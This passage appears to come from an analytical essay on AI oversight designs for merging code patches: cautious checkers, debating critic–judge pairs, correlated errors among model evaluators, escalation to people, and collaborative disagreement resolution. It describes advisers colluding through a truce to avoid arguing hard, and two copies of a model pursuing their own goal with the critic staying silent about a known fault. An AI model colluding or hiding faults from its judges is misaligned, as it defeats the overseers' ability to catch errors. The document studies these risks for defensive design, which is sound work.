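Without an experiment that tests both designs on the same proposals, an invented example can show how they might compare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches are flawed. A cautious checker catches 95% of the flawed patches and rejects 20% of the good ones. In an opposed pair, the critic finds the fault in 90% of the flawed patches, and the judge upholds 95% of these objections. The judge also rejects 5% of the good patches because of mistaken objections. A third design merges a patch only if both the checker and the pair's judge accept it.

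| Design | Flawed patches merged | Good patches refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious checker | 5 | 180 |
| Opposed pair | 14.5 | 45 |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 0.7 | 216 |
| Both must accept, some shared misses | 2.6 | 216 |

The pair makes a third as many total errors as the checker, but merges almost three times as many flawed patches. Replacing the pair with the checker would prevent 9.5 bad merges but refuse 135 more good patches. The replacement is worthwhile if a bad merge does more than about 14 times as much harm as refusing a good patch.

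If the errors are independent, however, the checker alone is never the best of the three designs. The pair causes the least total harm when a bad merge is less than about 12 times as harmful as a needless refusal. Above that ratio, requiring both the pair and the checker to accept causes the least. This ignores the expense of running both.

The last row shows the results if the critic misses half of the flawed patches that the checker misses. Of the five that get past the checker, the critic finds 2.5 and the judge upholds its objections to 2.4, so 2.6 get through. That is more than three times as many as with independent errors, although neither design has become less accurate on its own. If the critic missed everything the checker missed, adding the pair would block 36 more good patches without preventing any bad merges.

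The combination would block fewer good patches if the pair and the checker mistakenly refused the same ones. If all 45 good patches that the pair rejects were among the 180 that the checker refuses, the combination would block 180 instead of 216.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Let *r* be the average correlation between evaluators' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. A panel of *n* evaluators then has an effective number of votes of

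*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula compares variances. If each evaluator's error has variance σ², the average error of *n* evaluators has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the *m* for which this equals σ²/*m*, the variance of the average error of *m* independent evaluators. Adding evaluators cannot raise the effective number above 1/*r*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors.

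Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguity in some of the items doesn't fully explain this, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes on the full set to 1.94.

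More capable models may share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of model similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

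*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that newer models often err on the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of much smaller open-weight models, so adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's equivalent in independent votes, from 1.88 to 3.83.

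Panels with more effective votes did not always reach better verdicts. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because the small models were much less accurate. On a second test, which covered answer safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding a weak evaluator with unusual blind spots can therefore raise or lower a panel's accuracy.

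In the patch example, the shared misses in the last row of the table correspond to a correlation of about 0.25 between the checker's misses and the pair's. If the correlation were 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, 3.7 flawed patches would get through. At 0.56, the pair would miss nearly every flawed patch the checker misses. These figures are only rough guides, because researchers measured the correlations on other tasks and counted all errors, not just missed faults.

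### Why the average correlation is not enough

A designer who requires every evaluator to approve a patch needs to know how often all of them miss the same flaw. The average correlation between pairs of evaluators doesn't determine this. Suppose three evaluators each miss 100 of 1,000 flawed patches, and any two share 30 of those misses. All three might miss the same 30, or each pair might miss a different 30. The correlations are identical, but requiring unanimous approval lets through 30 flawed patches in the first case and none in the second. A majority vote lets through 30 in the first case and 90 in the second.

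Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. The observed rate is imprecise because it rests on 17 problems. Still, no method that selects one of the models' answers, such as a vote or a debate in which a judge picks a debater's answer, could have been right on more than 94.8% of these problems.

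Choosing evaluators from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer. In Kohli's panel, however, the difference was small, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

A checker's verdict can also depend on which model made the proposal. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for the accuracy of the models being marked. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model as right 67%.

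*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers, checkers or both. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Checking answers from another family improved results most. A maintainer should therefore avoid using the coding agent's own model as the checker, and should also test candidates on patches with known faults to see which faults they miss in common.

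### Faults that neither adviser reports

Opposed rewards give a critic an incentive to expose faults but don't improve its ability to see them. If the proposer and critic both wrongly believe that a library function handles empty lists, opposing the proposer won't help the critic catch that error. A larger reward may make the critic search longer, but that helps only if the search could reveal the fault.

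Collusion differs from shared error because a colluding critic knows about a fault and keeps quiet. Constant-sum rewards give the advisers no reason to collude, even in repeated debates, because the rewards add up to the same amount each time. The advisers' opposition can weaken if they also care about something else, such as saving effort.

Suppose an adviser gains 1 by winning a debate and loses 0.1 by arguing hard. Two equally matched advisers each win half the time, so each averages 0.4 if both argue hard and 0.5 if neither does. If only one argues hard, it wins 80% of the time and averages 0.7, while the other averages 0.2. In a single debate, each does best by arguing hard. If they meet indefinitely, they can keep a truce in which neither argues hard by threatening to argue hard forever after any breach. Keeping the truce is worthwhile if each adviser values the next debate at least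 two thirds as much as the current one. Changing opponents and erasing memory between debates would make such a truce harder to maintain.

Two copies of one model might not need repeated debates to cooperate, since each could predict what the other would do. If the model had acquired a goal of its own, such as getting a certain piece of code merged, both copies could pursue it, and the critic might put that goal ahead of winning the debate. A different model is less likely to have the same goal, although it may still miss the same errors.

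Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven safety methods by the conditions that could make them fail. They consider collusion a clear danger for debate. They leave open whether it is also a danger for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals that could serve as a cautious checker. Debate also requires answers to be easier to check than to produce, but they think Scientist AI does not require this. They expect Scientist AI's main weakness to be lower performance, which would tempt developers to use something else. A very large or sudden jump in AI capabilities might make both methods fail.

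Opposing pairs and conservative checkers have mostly different weaknesses, which gives some reason to combine them. Dung and Mai illustrate the potential benefit with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. But their analysis is exploratory and deals with general weaknesses, so a maintainer can't use it to predict whether a particular critic and checker will miss the same patches.

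### A critic with a cautious judge

A designer can make the pair's own judge more cautious instead of adding a separate checker. In the patch example, a judge that upheld every correct objection would still merge 10 flawed patches, because the critic never mentions their faults. The checker merges only 5 flawed patches, so caution about objections alone can't match it.

To do better, the judge must sometimes refuse a patch even when the critic is silent. One way is to put the burden of proof on the proposer, which is the better rule in Shin's model when the proposer is better informed. The judge might require the proposer to supply tests before accepting a patch. If the proposer chose all the tests, they could leave out the empty list that the critic overlooked. Randomly generated inputs might reveal a fault that neither adviser thought of.

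A cautious judge also gives a critic rewarded for refusals more reason to raise doubts it can't support. The critic should therefore be free to agree, or should be penalized when an objection fails. The judge still has to check what the critic reports.

Telling a model judge that it may withhold a verdict might not make it cautious enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that model judges too rarely gave verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions let them answer that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. Refusing only when the judge reports low confidence can miss such cases, because the judge may be confident even when the evidence conflicts. A designer could instead make refusal automatic whenever the proposer has not answered a reproducible failure, such as an input that crashes the program.

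### Refusing or escalating when evaluators disagree

Requiring both the checker and the pair to accept is the strictest way to handle disagreement, because either can block a patch. Escalation sends the disputed patches to a person instead. In the example with independent errors, the checker and the pair disagree about 225 patches, of which 18 are flawed and 207 are good. Suppose a reviewer has time to examine all 225 properly, catches 90% of the flawed ones and rejects 5% of the good ones. The system then merges about 2.5 flawed patches and refuses about 19 good ones. If both had to accept, it would merge 0.7 flawed patches and refuse 216 good ones.

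Escalation is therefore much less wasteful, provided the reviewer isn't overloaded. But it can't catch a patch that both evaluators wrongly accept. With the shared misses assumed earlier, about 4 flawed patches get through, including 2.6 that the reviewer never sees.

Another model may be a poor substitute for the reviewer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Their errors were correlated, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little.

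Breast cancer screening provides data on escalation between people. In Norway's programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees anything suspicious, they discuss whether to recall the woman for further tests, and consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. Neither is rewarded for opposing the other, so the programme resembles two checkers more than a debate. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years after their mammograms were read this way.

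Screening found 3,024 cancers. For 697 of them (23%), only one of the two radiologists had been suspicious, so a rule that recalled women only when both were suspicious would have missed these cancers. But in most disagreements, the suspicion was a false alarm. The radiologists disagreed about 35,818 women and, after discussion, decided not to recall three quarters of them.

Another 911 women received a cancer diagnosis between screenings. Both radiologists had passed the mammogram in 735 of these cases (80.7%), so no disagreement prompted a second look. Earlier reviews had found that only 20% to 25% of such cancers were visible on the previous mammogram, so many of these passes were probably not mistakes. In 117 cases (12.8%), at least one radiologist had been suspicious, but after discussion they decided not to recall the woman. Discussion spared many women unnecessary tests, but it also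 led radiologists to set aside some suspicions that may have been right.

Letting either reader trigger a recall finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings and the number of false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7, which is between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer. If an AI system replaces one reader, the workload depends on how often it disagrees with the other. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, simulations may underestimate this workload, and real data are scarce.

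### Letting the advisers resolve their disagreement

Advisers can also try to settle a dispute themselves before a judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this with pairs of models that had given different answers to the same question. In each round, both models read the other's argument, looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and then either kept their answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds. A weaker model then read the exchange and gave the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending its original answer.

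The theory assumes that one of the two original answers is right and that both models honestly look for the truth. It also assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the models agree on. If they still disagree, the judge nearly always picks one of their answers, and a judge with no ability picks at random.

Jiang and colleagues prove three results:

- Advice can be guaranteed to help, or at least do no harm, only if the judge is weaker than the better adviser. Otherwise, two poor advisers could agree on a wrong answer that the judge would have avoided alone.
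- The judge's accuracy is roughly the chance that the advisers agree on the right answer, plus the chance that they still disagree and the judge picks correctly. If they nearly always agree, the judge's ability hardly matters.
- If the judge is weak enough and the advisers' confidence is accurate enough, resolution is at least as accurate as debate.

The third result measures confidence by the squared gap between the probability an adviser assigns to the right answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the adviser ends up with the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the average squared gap is at most β for both advisers, each ends up wrong with probability at most 4β, so both are right with probability at least 1 − 8β. A very weak judge of a debate is right about half the time, and the bound exceeds that only if β is below 1/16 (0.0625).

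The experiments couldn't show that this condition held. Jiang and colleagues converted the models' stated confidence into probabilities of 25%, 50% or 75%, so even a perfect record would have given a β of 0.0625. The lowest β they report for any type of decision was 0.068. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the results, which have to be judged on the experimental evidence alone.

The study used 620 multiple-choice questions from difficult academic tests, and only one of the two models had the right answer to each question. The table averages over two pairs of advisers, two weak judges and three tests.

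| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after independent arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Judge after collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Original answer of the better adviser, without a judge | 64.6% |

Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and test, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But debate was a weak baseline here, because it was barely more useful to these judges than picking one of the two answers at random, which would have been right half the time. Judges did better reading independent arguments from both advisers than reading debates.

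The weak judge also contributed almost nothing to the resolution method. The advisers reached agreement on 607 questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the weak judges, adopted their answer on 605. The method did well with weak judges mainly because it left the decision to the advisers. Jiang and colleagues tested stronger judges with one pair of advisers, and debate was about 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than resolution.

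On average, always taking the better adviser's original answer would have been slightly more accurate than resolution, although a maintainer may not know which adviser is better. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 67.6% through resolution, compared with 64.9% for Kimi K2's original answers, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 56.5%, compared with 64.4% for Claude's original answers.

Another test gives better evidence that the discussion itself can help. Jiang and colleagues selected questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, so always following the same one would score about 50%. Resolution averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations and beat debate in 11 of them. But on the hardest test, GPT-4o and Claude scored only about 35%, so their discussions led them to the wrong answer more often than the right one.

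Resolution, then, did better than debate in these tests with cooperative advisers and a weak judge. The results don't support the stronger claim by Jiang and colleagues that resolution is structurally safer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest and argue that both methods are similarly vulnerable if they aren't. But a judge that accepts nearly every agreement has little protection if a dishonest adviser persuades the other, whereas the honest adviser in a debate keeps objecting.

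The choice of questions also excluded every case where both models started with the same wrong answer. A maintainer could limit the damage from false agreement by recording each adviser's verdict before the discussion, as the Norwegian programme does, and having a person review a sample of undisputed patches.
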